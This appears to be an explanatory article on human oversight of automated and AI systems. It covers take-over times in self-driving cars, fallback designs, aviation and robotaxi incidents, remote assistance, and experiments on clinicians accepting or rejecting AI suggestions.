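People also make confident errors. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo and colleagues asked participants whether they were sure of their answers to tasks using everyday photographs and videos. The participants were unsure about only 63 of the 522 tasks, and they felt sure of 27 of their 36 wrong answers.

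An operator can choose which outputs to check by the consequences of an error as well as by the model's confidence. If missing a particular error would cost $100,000 instead of $10,000, the reviewer in the example is worth paying once the chance of error exceeds about 0.17%. A pressure reading close to the danger mark may therefore be worth checking even when the model's confidence is 99%.

For the remaining outputs, the quality of the check matters more than the choice of threshold. Suppose the doubtful tenth contains only 6 of the plant's 20 errors instead of 16, leaving 14 in the other 900 readings. Having the reviewer check those 900 would still lose about $10 per reading, because the reviewer would spoil about nine correct ones. A check that corrected the same share of errors for the same $5 but spoiled only 1 in 1,000 correct readings would gain about $79 per reading, and the plant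 could afford to check everything.

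## What can a fallback do when there are only seconds to act?

A check that rarely spoils a correct reading is still useless if the correction comes after the pipe has burst. For a person to prevent the harm, five steps must fit within the time budget:

detection + alert + understanding + decision + action ≤ time budget

Software or a sensor first has to detect that an output is wrong or missing, and alert the person. The person then has to understand the situation, decide what to do and act. Researchers who study automated driving measure the last three steps together as the take-over time. It runs from the alert, or from the hazard if there is no alert, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button.

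### How quickly drivers take over

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average take-over times from 129 studies, nearly all in driving simulators. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72. The mean was 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 in situations with low urgency. Drivers use extra time when they have it, for instance to check the mirrors, so a slow take-over isn't always a bad one.

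Drivers holding a phone or another device took an average of 1.33 seconds longer to take over. Drivers were about a second faster the second time they had to take over. Many of the experiments repeated the task, so their averages may be too optimistic for a driver who hasn't had to take over for months.

Suppose a car is driving itself at 100 km/h while its driver talks on the phone, and its sensors detect a stationary truck 200 metres ahead. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs 55 metres to stop. It must therefore start braking within the first 145 metres, which takes 5.2 seconds. If detection and the alert take half a second, the driver has 4.7 seconds to start braking.

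The average driver would take over within 4.7 seconds. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed 100 articles, including an experiment with urgent take-overs in dense traffic. Young drivers who were on the phone took 3.66 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.24 seconds. But take-over times usually have a long tail of slow responses. If these times follow a lognormal distribution, as such data often do, about 18% of the drivers would need more than 4.7 seconds.

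The result depends heavily on speed:

| Speed | Time until braking must start | Time left for the driver | Drivers who respond too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 km/h | 7.4 s | 6.9 s | 2% |
| 100 km/h | 5.2 s | 4.7 s | 18% |
| 130 km/h | 3.0 s | 2.5 s | 85% |

The 85% is probably too high, because drivers hurry when they have less time. But several of the studies that Zhang and de Winter's team collected found fast but hazardous braking or steering when time was short. The averages also leave out drivers who never responded. For these reasons, the team warns against using its results to set a safe time budget. Crashes come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

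Drivers on real roads can be faster. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 take-overs reported by four manufacturers. The average is probably this low because these were test drivers who were already watching the road. Liang and colleagues suggest that a car should predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer. Warning every driver very early isn't a good substitute, because drivers may take the warning for a false alarm and ignore it. A car also can't warn about something its sensors haven't detected yet, but it can drive more slowly when its driver is busy.

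### Fallbacks that need no person

Software can respond within milliseconds, so it is the only realistic option when there is a second or less to act. One method is two-out-of-three voting, in which the system reads three sensors and uses the middle value. If they show 3.0, 3.1 and 9.0 bar, the system uses 3.1. If each sensor is wrong 1% of the time and the errors are independent, two or more are wrong at once only about 0.03% of the time. If a tenth of each sensor's errors instead have a cause that affects all three, the figure rises to about 0.12%, and most of the risk comes from that shared cause.

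A system can't tell from two disagreeing sensors alone which one is right, but detecting the disagreement can be enough if the system can do without the function that relies on them. The Boeing 737 MAX had two sensors for the angle at which air meets the wing, but MCAS, a program that could push the nose down automatically, used only one of them at a time. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. A second crash, of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, killed 157 people in March 2019.

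In its final report (2019), Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found that MCAS's reliance on a single sensor contributed to the Lion Air crash, as did mistaken assumptions about how pilots would respond to a malfunction. Boeing had expected crews to recognise and counter the unwanted movement within seconds. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree too much. MCAS used fixed rules and no machine learning.

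Air France flight 447 had three airspeed systems, and they failed together. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked its pitot tubes, the forward-facing tubes that measure airspeed. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, this made the various sources of air data unreliable. A majority vote among sensors can't help when most of them are wrong. The autopilot disconnected, the crew lost control, and all 228 people on board died. This aircraft's flight software didn't use machine learning either.

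Range and rate limits are even simpler than voting: they reject impossible values and impossibly fast changes. Engineers can also limit a system's actions, for instance by capping how far automated steering can turn the wheels in a tenth of a second. One bad camera image then can't steer the car into the next lane, but the cap could also prevent a necessary swerve.

Such limits fail when the true value lies outside them. The A330's software discarded readings from its angle sensors whenever the measured airspeed was below 60 knots, since an airliner in normal flight is never that slow. Flight 447 had stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift, and its measured speed fell below 60 knots. The stall warning stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. When a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the measured speed rose and the warning started again.

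If a reading is missing, a system can temporarily keep using the last good value, which the display should mark as old. The longest safe time is the tolerance divided by the fastest rate at which the true value can change. If the tolerance is 0.2 bar and the pressure can rise by up to 0.05 bar per second, the old reading is usable for four seconds.

Discarding old information too soon can also be dangerous. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road. This car did use machine-learned perception. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its label for her between vehicle, bicycle and "other". Each time the label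 changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it failed to predict that she would cross in front of the car.

### A simpler controller in reserve

A more capable fallback keeps a second controller ready. The computer scientist Lui Sha described this design, the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Engineers also call it run-time assurance. A complex controller, which may use machine learning, normally runs the system. A monitor checks whether a much simpler controller could still keep the system safe, and must switch to it before it loses that ability. Engineers need to verify only the monitor and the simple controller, however hard the complex one is to analyse.

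In the car, the simple controller might just brake in its lane. If switching takes 0.3 seconds, the car travels 8 metres at 100 km/h before it starts to brake, and then another 55 metres while braking. The monitor therefore has to switch while a stationary obstacle is still at least 63 metres away. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, the distance is 105 metres, so a monitor set for a dry road would switch too late.

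The monitor also needs the distance to the obstacle. If it uses the same perception software as the complex controller, and that software misses a truck, neither controller will brake. A separate radar helps, but radar can also produce false detections, and braking hard for no reason can cause a crash from behind. This reliance on perception is the design's main weakness for tasks that depend on seeing. Engineers can prove that a braking rule works when the measured distances are correct, but they have no comparable proof that a perception system will recognise every pedestrian.

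### Stopping safely, and when that is impossible

When no other fallback is left, a self-driving car should reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, usually by parking at the side of the road. To do this, it needs working brakes and steering, a suitable place to stop, and enough perception to find that place.

On 31 March 2026, a suspected system failure stopped many of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis in the middle of roads in Wuhan, China. Police estimated that at least 100 cars were affected, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) says police reported no injuries. But some cars stalled on overpasses and elevated roads, and Gioino (2026) reports that passengers were trapped for up to two hours. A car stopped on a fast road can be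 hit from behind, and its passengers may not be able to leave safely on foot.

Some systems cannot stop safely. An airliner at 35,000 feet has to keep flying, and a ventilator has to keep a patient breathing. Their fallback must be a reduced way of operating. For example, pilots who lose their airspeed readings can hold a fixed nose angle and engine power until the readings return, which is roughly what the crew of flight 447 needed to do.

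### Two people who were not ready

The captain of flight 447 had left the cockpit to rest, so two copilots were at the controls when the autopilot disconnected. One of them pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. According to FlightGlobal, the French investigators' *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (BEA, 2012) attributes the excessive control inputs to the "startle effect" and the shock of the disconnection. A lack of training in manual flying at high altitude made the problem worse.

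The airspeed readings recovered within about a minute, and the aircraft hit the water around three and a half minutes after that. By the standards of take-over research, the pilots had plenty of time. They responded quickly but never completed the first step of the take-over, understanding the situation. According to Flying, the investigators described a crew that was "completely surprised" and ended in a "total loss of cognitive control". A short take-over time is therefore weak evidence that a handover will succeed, especially if the person's first action makes the situation worse.

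In Tempe, the person had less time but a much simpler task. The car was travelling at about 70 km/h, and firm braking would have stopped it in 27 metres. To stop in time, someone had to start braking no later than about 1.4 seconds before impact, which was 4.2 seconds after the software first detected the pedestrian. Most attentive drivers could have done that if they saw her about as early as the sensors did.

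Bus & Motorcoach News, citing the NTSB's findings, reported that video from inside the car showed the operator looking away from the road, toward the bottom of the centre console, where she had placed her phone. The software didn't alert her when it first detected the pedestrian, so the human fallback depended entirely on her watching the road.

The automatic fallback was weak as well. The software detected an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, according to Smart Cities Dive. Firm braking would have slowed the car to about 26 km/h if it had reached full force at once. But Uber had programmed the software to delay emergency braking by one second to avoid reacting to false alarms. It had also switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

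A camera that watches the driver can warn about inattention, but it isn't enough on its own. The NTSB (2026) lists limitations of driver monitoring systems among the safety issues in its report on crashes involving Ford's partial automation.

### Remote assistance for robotaxis

A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so its operator employs people who help from an office. Waymo, a US robotaxi company, describes its system in *Advice, not control* (2026). When a car's software encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to a remote agent, who answers a question or suggests a path. The software can use or reject the advice. Agents don't watch the cars continuously. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43.

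Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, described a similar arrangement to US Senator Edward Markey, who was investigating remote assistance. If nobody answers a truck's request for help, it should still be able to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Tesla gives its staff more control, letting them drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. None of the seven companies Markey questioned would disclose how often their staff step in.

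A signal between a Waymo car and an agent typically takes 150 milliseconds within the United States and 250 milliseconds to or from the company's centres in the Philippines. The agent then has to look at the scene and respond. Waymo told the senator in its letter that the whole process takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the requests aren't meant for avoiding collisions. In the earlier example of a pedestrian stepping into the road, the car had about 1.2 seconds to start braking.

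Even an agent with enough time can give the wrong answer. According to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car without passengers stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The bus was picking up students, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car's software sent an agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

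Stopping had been correct, so the agent's answer caused a false override. The software could have rejected the advice but didn't. There was no crash, and five other vehicles also passed the bus. Waymo had already recalled its cars for a software update because of similar incidents. Chen (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* that the US road safety regulator was investigating in November 2026 whether that update had worked.

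Remote assistance also depends on the software detecting that it may need help. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars at the end of November. Some had entered closed freeway lanes, and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. If a car's software confidently classifies a closed lane as open, nothing triggers a request for help.

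### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but their software sometimes sends a request for an agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The power cut caused a spike in these requests, and some cars waited at junctions for an answer.

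Even a modest overload can cause long delays. Suppose 40 agents can each answer three requests a minute, or 120 in total. If the cars send 150 a minute, the backlog grows by 30 every minute. After ten minutes, 300 requests are waiting, and a new one waits two and a half minutes. A team large enough for ordinary days can therefore fall far behind when one event affects hundreds of cars at once.

In a later filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) said that its cars had few problems for the first few hours, but requests surged at about 5 pm. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. More than 96% of those stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The count includes stops in ordinary traffic jams, so it overstates how many were due to slow answers.

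SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases. It also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this number probably refers to stops, since only 829 cars were in the area. At least three cars obstructed emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked the road for firefighters on their way to two fires.

Waiting at a junction was mostly an inconvenience for the passengers, but the delay was urgent for people outside the cars, such as whoever needed the ambulance. A fallback that is safe for one car can be harmful when hundreds of cars use it at once. Some robotaxis blocked one another, and Stanford CIS points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first. That is difficult if the software and the agents treat each car separately.

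Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cause seemed to be an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. Waymo's changes address both operations and software. An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Staff can also mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there send fewer requests.

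### Hand over to people, or design them out?

The best argument for handing over to people is that they can deal with situations the designers didn't foresee. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the crew faced the same faulty sensor, switched off the electric trim that MCAS was using, and landed safely. Before flight 447, other crews had lost their airspeed readings to ice and kept control. Successful rescues get much less attention than crashes, so we can't tell from accident reports alone how often handovers fail.

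A person who rarely has to act will often be distracted or out of practice when they need to. Better alerts can't fully solve this. Zhang and colleagues recommend giving drivers more time, such as by using longer-range sensors, instead of developing new kinds of alert that might save a fraction of a second. They also recommend training drivers to take over and banning handheld devices wherever a take-over could be urgent.

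Removing people also has a drawback. If Waymo's cars ask for fewer confirmations at dark signals, they cause less congestion, but agents have fewer chances to stop a car that is about to make a mistake. Waymo hasn't published how many mistakes those confirmations prevented, so outsiders can't tell whether the change makes the cars safer. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage shows a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance.

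The choice of fallback should depend on how long the automation can keep the situation stable without help. If a car can slow down and pull over by itself, a person can take a minute to decide what it should do next. If it can't, the time allowed for taking over has to be long enough for slow and surprised people. A designer who assumes an average take-over time of 2.72 seconds will leave many of them too little time.

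At the plant from the earlier examples, the pipe can withstand 3.4 bar and the operator opens a relief valve at 3.2. If the pressure can rise by 0.05 bar per second, the operator may have only four seconds to open the valve, which is too little for someone who first has to walk to it. A spring-loaded valve that opens by itself at 3.3 bar needs neither an AI reading nor a quick response, so the operator can spend the next few minutes finding out why the pressure rose.

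## How often do people accept wrong outputs when they check?

People may accept a wrong output even when they have several minutes to check it. Experiments with doctors vary widely in how often this happens. In one, false alerts made no difference to the most experienced doctors. In another, the least experienced doctors misjudged four out of five cases where the AI's suggestion was wrong. Doctors also reject correct suggestions.

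### Heart sounds from a failing system

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an AI system gets steadily worse while people supervise it. They had 48 participants classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with an AI recommendation to help. They call all the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents (who practise under supervision) and 11 were experienced doctors.

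Participants read in the instructions that the AI was 96% accurate in validation tests. They then classified 40 sounds in four blocks of ten. The researchers edited the AI's recommendations so that 90% were correct in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the fourth. In the fourth block, they also paired each sound with the visual display of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

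Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. There were only two possible answers, so every mistake in the last block meant agreeing with the AI, and participants accepted 42% of its wrong recommendations. They would have misjudged some of those sounds without help, so the AI didn't cause all of these errors.

Half of the participants classified each sound on their own before they saw the AI's recommendation. Their unaided accuracy stayed about the same across all four blocks. In the last three blocks, participants who had seen the recommendations scored above the AI but below this unaided accuracy. They caught some of the AI's errors, but on average they would have done better to ignore its recommendations.

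The first block had the opposite problem. Copying the AI every time would have scored 90%, but participants averaged 81%. They must therefore have rejected at least 9.5% of the correct recommendations, or about 21% if they also caught every wrong one. Both figures are far above the 1% false override rate in the earlier plant example, though a faint murmur is harder to judge than a clear dial.

After the experiment, only 12.5% of the participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and 37.5% did so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Average trust in the AI fell from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Participants who judged first lost confidence in their own initial judgements sooner than they lost trust in the AI, although those judgements were as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues suspect that the stated 96% led people to doubt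 themselves before they doubted the system. They didn't vary that number, so this explanation is untested.

The researchers had expected people who judged first to resist wrong recommendations better. Over the whole experiment, the two groups did about equally well. In the last block, those who judged first got 52% right, while those who saw the recommendation first got 65% right. The difference in how the two groups' scores changed across the blocks was statistically significant, but individual scores varied so much that the gap in the last block alone could be due to chance. The experiment is weak evidence that judging first does harm and no evidence that it helps.

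Everyone heard the blocks in the same order, so tiredness might have contributed to the decline, but unaided scores stayed steady, so it is unlikely to be the main cause. The effects of the two faults in the last block are harder to separate, because the recommendations became completely wrong at the same time as the displays stopped matching the sounds.

### Mammograms with planted errors

Early accuracy also built up trust in an experiment on mammograms. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from an AI system but which the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

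| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made a large difference when the suggestion was wrong and almost none when it was right. But even the very experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. Thomas Dratsch called this surprising in a release from RSNA, a professional society for radiologists.

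These figures don't measure how many errors the suggestions caused. The scale has several categories, so a radiologist could reject a wrong suggestion and still choose the wrong rating. Some of the mammograms may also have been hard to rate even without a wrong suggestion, and the published summary doesn't report how accurately radiologists rated the same mammograms without suggestions.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, or bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Each group had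 too few readers to prove that experience gives full protection.

An AI can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. The readers' median detection rate for cancers the AI had missed was 71% without AI and 39% with it. Such omission errors may be harder to guard against than wrong suggestions because nothing on the screen prompts the reader to disagree. The study was small and contained unusually many AI errors.

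Effects are sometimes smaller. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert.

### How an AI's estimate pulls a person's own

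People often adjust too little from the first number or opinion they see, even when it is wrong. Psychologists call this anchoring. It can cause an error without anyone consciously deciding to trust the AI.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured how often 28 pathology experts accepted wrong AI outputs. The experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with estimates from a working AI model. About half of the model's estimates were highly accurate, and the rest contained substantial errors.

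On average, the AI helped, reducing the experts' typical error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points with no time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with a ten-second countdown.

The AI made the average estimate more accurate, but more experts moved to the wrong side of a threshold used for decisions than to the correct side. One common form of DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumor cells. In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI (about 7%), an expert moved from the correct side of 25% to the wrong side, in line with the AI. In 29 assessments, a correct AI estimate moved an expert from the wrong side to the correct one.

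The 7% is similar to the 6% to 11% that Rosbach and colleagues cite from earlier studies in other medical fields. It is a share of all 560 assessments, including those in which the AI was right, so it doesn't measure how often experts accepted wrong AI outputs. If the AI had been on the wrong side of 25% in a fifth of the assessments, or 112, the experts would have accepted at least 34% of its errors. However, nobody repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 changes may be ordinary day-to-day variation.

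In a statistical model of the final estimates, the experts' own first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44. If an expert first correctly judged that a sample had 20% tumor cells but the AI estimated 40%, the final estimate would be 0.55 × 20 + 0.44 × 40, or about 29%. The expert would have rejected most of the AI's error but would still approve a sample with too few tumor cells, and the sequencing could then miss a mutation.

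Averaging two estimates is sensible when both are about equally good and their errors are independent, but the experts also moved toward bad estimates. They gave these less weight, which suggests they recognised some of them, but didn't ignore them completely.

There were 19 wrong changes with the countdown and 19 without it, but the average error was larger with it, at 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4. People also gave the AI's estimate more weight under the countdown, 0.48 compared with 0.41. Nineteen cases are too few to settle how much time pressure matters, and a countdown may not create the same pressure as a long list of waiting patients.

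### When outcomes contradict the AI

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians would discover that an AI was faulty by seeing what happened to their patients. The disease and the drug were invented. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients one at a time. An AI had labelled 30 as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

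The labels had no bearing on whether patients recovered. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the second, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Correct rating |
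|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: share treated | 89% | 56% | – |
| Effective drug: average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% | – |
| Useless drug: average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels and believed them afterwards. In the second experiment, they also concluded that a useless drug worked.

Part of the reason is that following the labels produced evidence that seemed to support them. In the first experiment, an average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the 30 others. About 19 patients in the first group would then recover, compared with 14 in the second. This difference came entirely from the physician's choices about whom to treat. To notice that, the physician had to look at the treated patients alone, about 70% of whom recovered in each group. A plant operator who vents a pipe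 whenever the AI reads a high pressure faces a similar difficulty if the only feedback is that the pipe never bursts.

The physicians had no reason at the start to think the labels were wrong, and in real work they would know more about the drug and the patients. The effect may not depend on the labels coming from an AI. An earlier experiment by the same team found the same pattern in ordinary internet users who were not told that the labels came from an AI. In the first of the new experiments, physicians who viewed AI more favourably did not follow the labels significantly more.

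### Rejecting correct outputs

While the physicians in those experiments accepted wrong AI outputs, cardiologists in another experiment often rejected correct ones. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five cardiologists recognised a dangerous narrowing of the heart's main outlet valve. Each cardiologist read the same 200 heart ultrasounds twice, once with AI and once without. According to a panel of experts, half of the ultrasounds showed severe narrowing.

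The AI flagged all 100 severe cases, so the cardiologists could have found every one by accepting its flags. Without AI they found 79.4%, and with it 83.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Even with correct flags, they still missed about four fifths as many cases as they did without AI. In most of these missed cases, the valve opening is very narrow but the pressure difference across it is low, which makes the disease look milder. The detection rate for cases of this type was 66.4% without AI and 71.7% with it. The AI cut the average reading time from about 6 minutes to 4.5.

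The cardiologists had some reason to doubt the AI. It also flagged 18 of the 50 cases that the panel had judged moderate, so 15% of its flags were not for severe disease. In an earlier US validation, the software found only 82.2% of severe cases. Echo IQ, which makes the software, sponsored the study, and three of the five authors worked for the company or received fees from it. This is a reason for caution about the perfect score, but the company had no obvious interest in finding that doctors ignored its product.

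The fault seen in five cardiologists at one hospital also appeared in a larger study. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School on this randomised study of 227 radiologists. By one common measure, the AI read chest X-rays better than 78% of them, but its help did not improve their performance on average. Rajpurkar's team concluded that the radiologists gave the AI's output too little weight, which the team calls automation neglect.

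Experience may contribute to both findings. More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, and very experienced radiologists were better at resisting wrong suggestions. In the valve study, less experienced cardiologists seemed more willing to accept the AI's correct prompts, but the difference was not statistically significant. If experienced people resist all advice more, hiring them as reviewers will reduce how often wrong outputs are accepted but may increase how often correct ones are rejected.

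### Do people and AI together beat the better of the two?

Across many studies, people do better with AI than without it, but usually worse than either the person or the AI, whichever is better, would do alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in standard deviations, using Hedges' g. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

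People with AI help outperformed people alone by 0.64, but did worse by 0.23 than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together improved performance by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, and reduced it by 0.54 when the AI was better.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one earlier experiment. In classifying bird pictures, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together only 69%. The suggested explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong about it.

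The same team's *AutoAnalysis* (2026) updates the comparison with many more experiments. The gain from combining people with AI, compared with people alone, is now 0.53, based on 1,955 results. Only 171 of those results also include the AI's score alone, and in these the combination is worse than the better of the person and the AI by 0.35. The margins of error for the old and new losses overlap, so the loss has not clearly grown, but it hasn't disappeared with newer AI either. A separate analysis of 52 healthcare studies, summarised in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, also found that teams beat both of their members less often than expected.

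These averages are a strong argument against assuming that a reviewer improves a good AI system, but a weaker one against having a reviewer, because most of them count every error equally. A reviewer who introduces ten harmless errors while catching one that would burst a pipe lowers accuracy but may still be worth paying.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reanalyzes a 2021 experiment question by question. Participants judged the sentiment of texts in two tasks and answered law school admission test questions in a third. On questions that the AI answered correctly, its help raised people's accuracy by 6 to 25 percentage points, depending on the task. On all 23 questions that it answered wrongly, people with its help did worse than people without it. Someone who took the AI's answer whenever it was right, and otherwise answered as a person would alone, would have outperformed both the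 AI and people working alone. People working with the AI achieved between 21% and 38% of that possible gain.

One objection to this research is that participants rarely had a chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that participants were told the correct answers as they went along in only ten. With such feedback, people and AI together outperformed the better of the two alone by 0.12. Without it, they did worse by 0.17. The evidence is tentative because both margins of error include zero and no study varied the feedback alone.

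The physicians who tested the invented drug got feedback and still didn't learn. But they saw only whether a patient recovered, which depended partly on chance and partly on their own decision to treat. Someone who learns after each mammogram whether there was a cancer has much clearer information, though in screening it can take years to arrive.

### Why a good record makes errors harder to catch

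People accept some wrong outputs because it is reasonable to do so. Suppose a doctor classifies 80% of heart sounds correctly and believes that the AI classifies 96% correctly, with independent errors. If they disagree on a sound, one of them must be right. The chance that the AI is right and the doctor wrong is 0.96 × 0.20 = 0.192, and the chance of the reverse is 0.04 × 0.80 = 0.032. On these figures, the AI is right in about 86% of disagreements, so a doctor with no other information should defer to it.

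If the AI's accuracy drops to 50% without the doctor knowing, the same calculation gives the AI only a 20% chance of being right when the two disagree. The doctor should then stop deferring to the AI, but the only sign of the drop is more frequent disagreement. A doctor who loses confidence can mistakenly blame the extra disagreements on their own errors, which is roughly what Schlicker and colleagues think happened.

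An AI with a good record also makes few errors, and people are bad at finding rare things. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 study in which Wolfe and colleagues had people search pictures for a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that researchers have since found the effect in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers, and that it is hard to reduce.

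Lapses in attention are one reason people accept wrong outputs. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared 60 people's searches for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of cases, and concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander. Reviewers' minds can easily wander when they check hundreds of correct AI outputs in a row.

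Suppose reviewers miss wrong AI outputs at the same rates as people missed targets in Wolfe's experiment. If an AI is wrong in 500 of 1,000 cases, the reviewer misses 35 errors. If it is wrong in only 10 of 1,000, the reviewer misses 3. The more accurate AI is still much safer overall, but each of its errors is about four times as likely to get through. The reviewer corrects only seven of its errors, so wrongly changing seven of its 990 correct outputs (about 0.7%) would cancel the benefit.

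Nobody has shown that AI errors follow exactly this curve. A reviewer who checks a gauge reading can compare a specific number with the dial, which may be easier than searching a picture for something that probably isn't there. Looking for a cancer the AI missed is much closer to Wolfe's task.

### What artificial experiments do to the estimates

Researchers need enough errors to measure how people respond to them. At a 1% error rate, a reader who checks 1,000 cases sees only ten errors. If the reader catches seven of them, the true catch rate could be from about 35% to 93%. Dratsch and colleagues avoided this problem by making 12 of 40 suggestions wrong, a rate that Sánchez describes as far above that of systems in clinical use.

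The high rate of wrong suggestions, 30%, exaggerates the total harm. Judging by their scores, the inexperienced radiologists rated about 62% of the 40 mammograms correctly. If only 3% of suggestions had been wrong and the radiologists had responded to correct and wrong suggestions as they did in the study, they would have rated about 78% correctly.

The radiologists might have responded differently if wrong suggestions had been rarer. A radiologist who sees one in every third or fourth case has many chances to become suspicious, while one who sees one a week has more reason to trust the system and less reason to look closely. An experiment with frequent wrong suggestions can therefore overstate the harm across all cases while understating the chance that someone accepts a particular wrong output.

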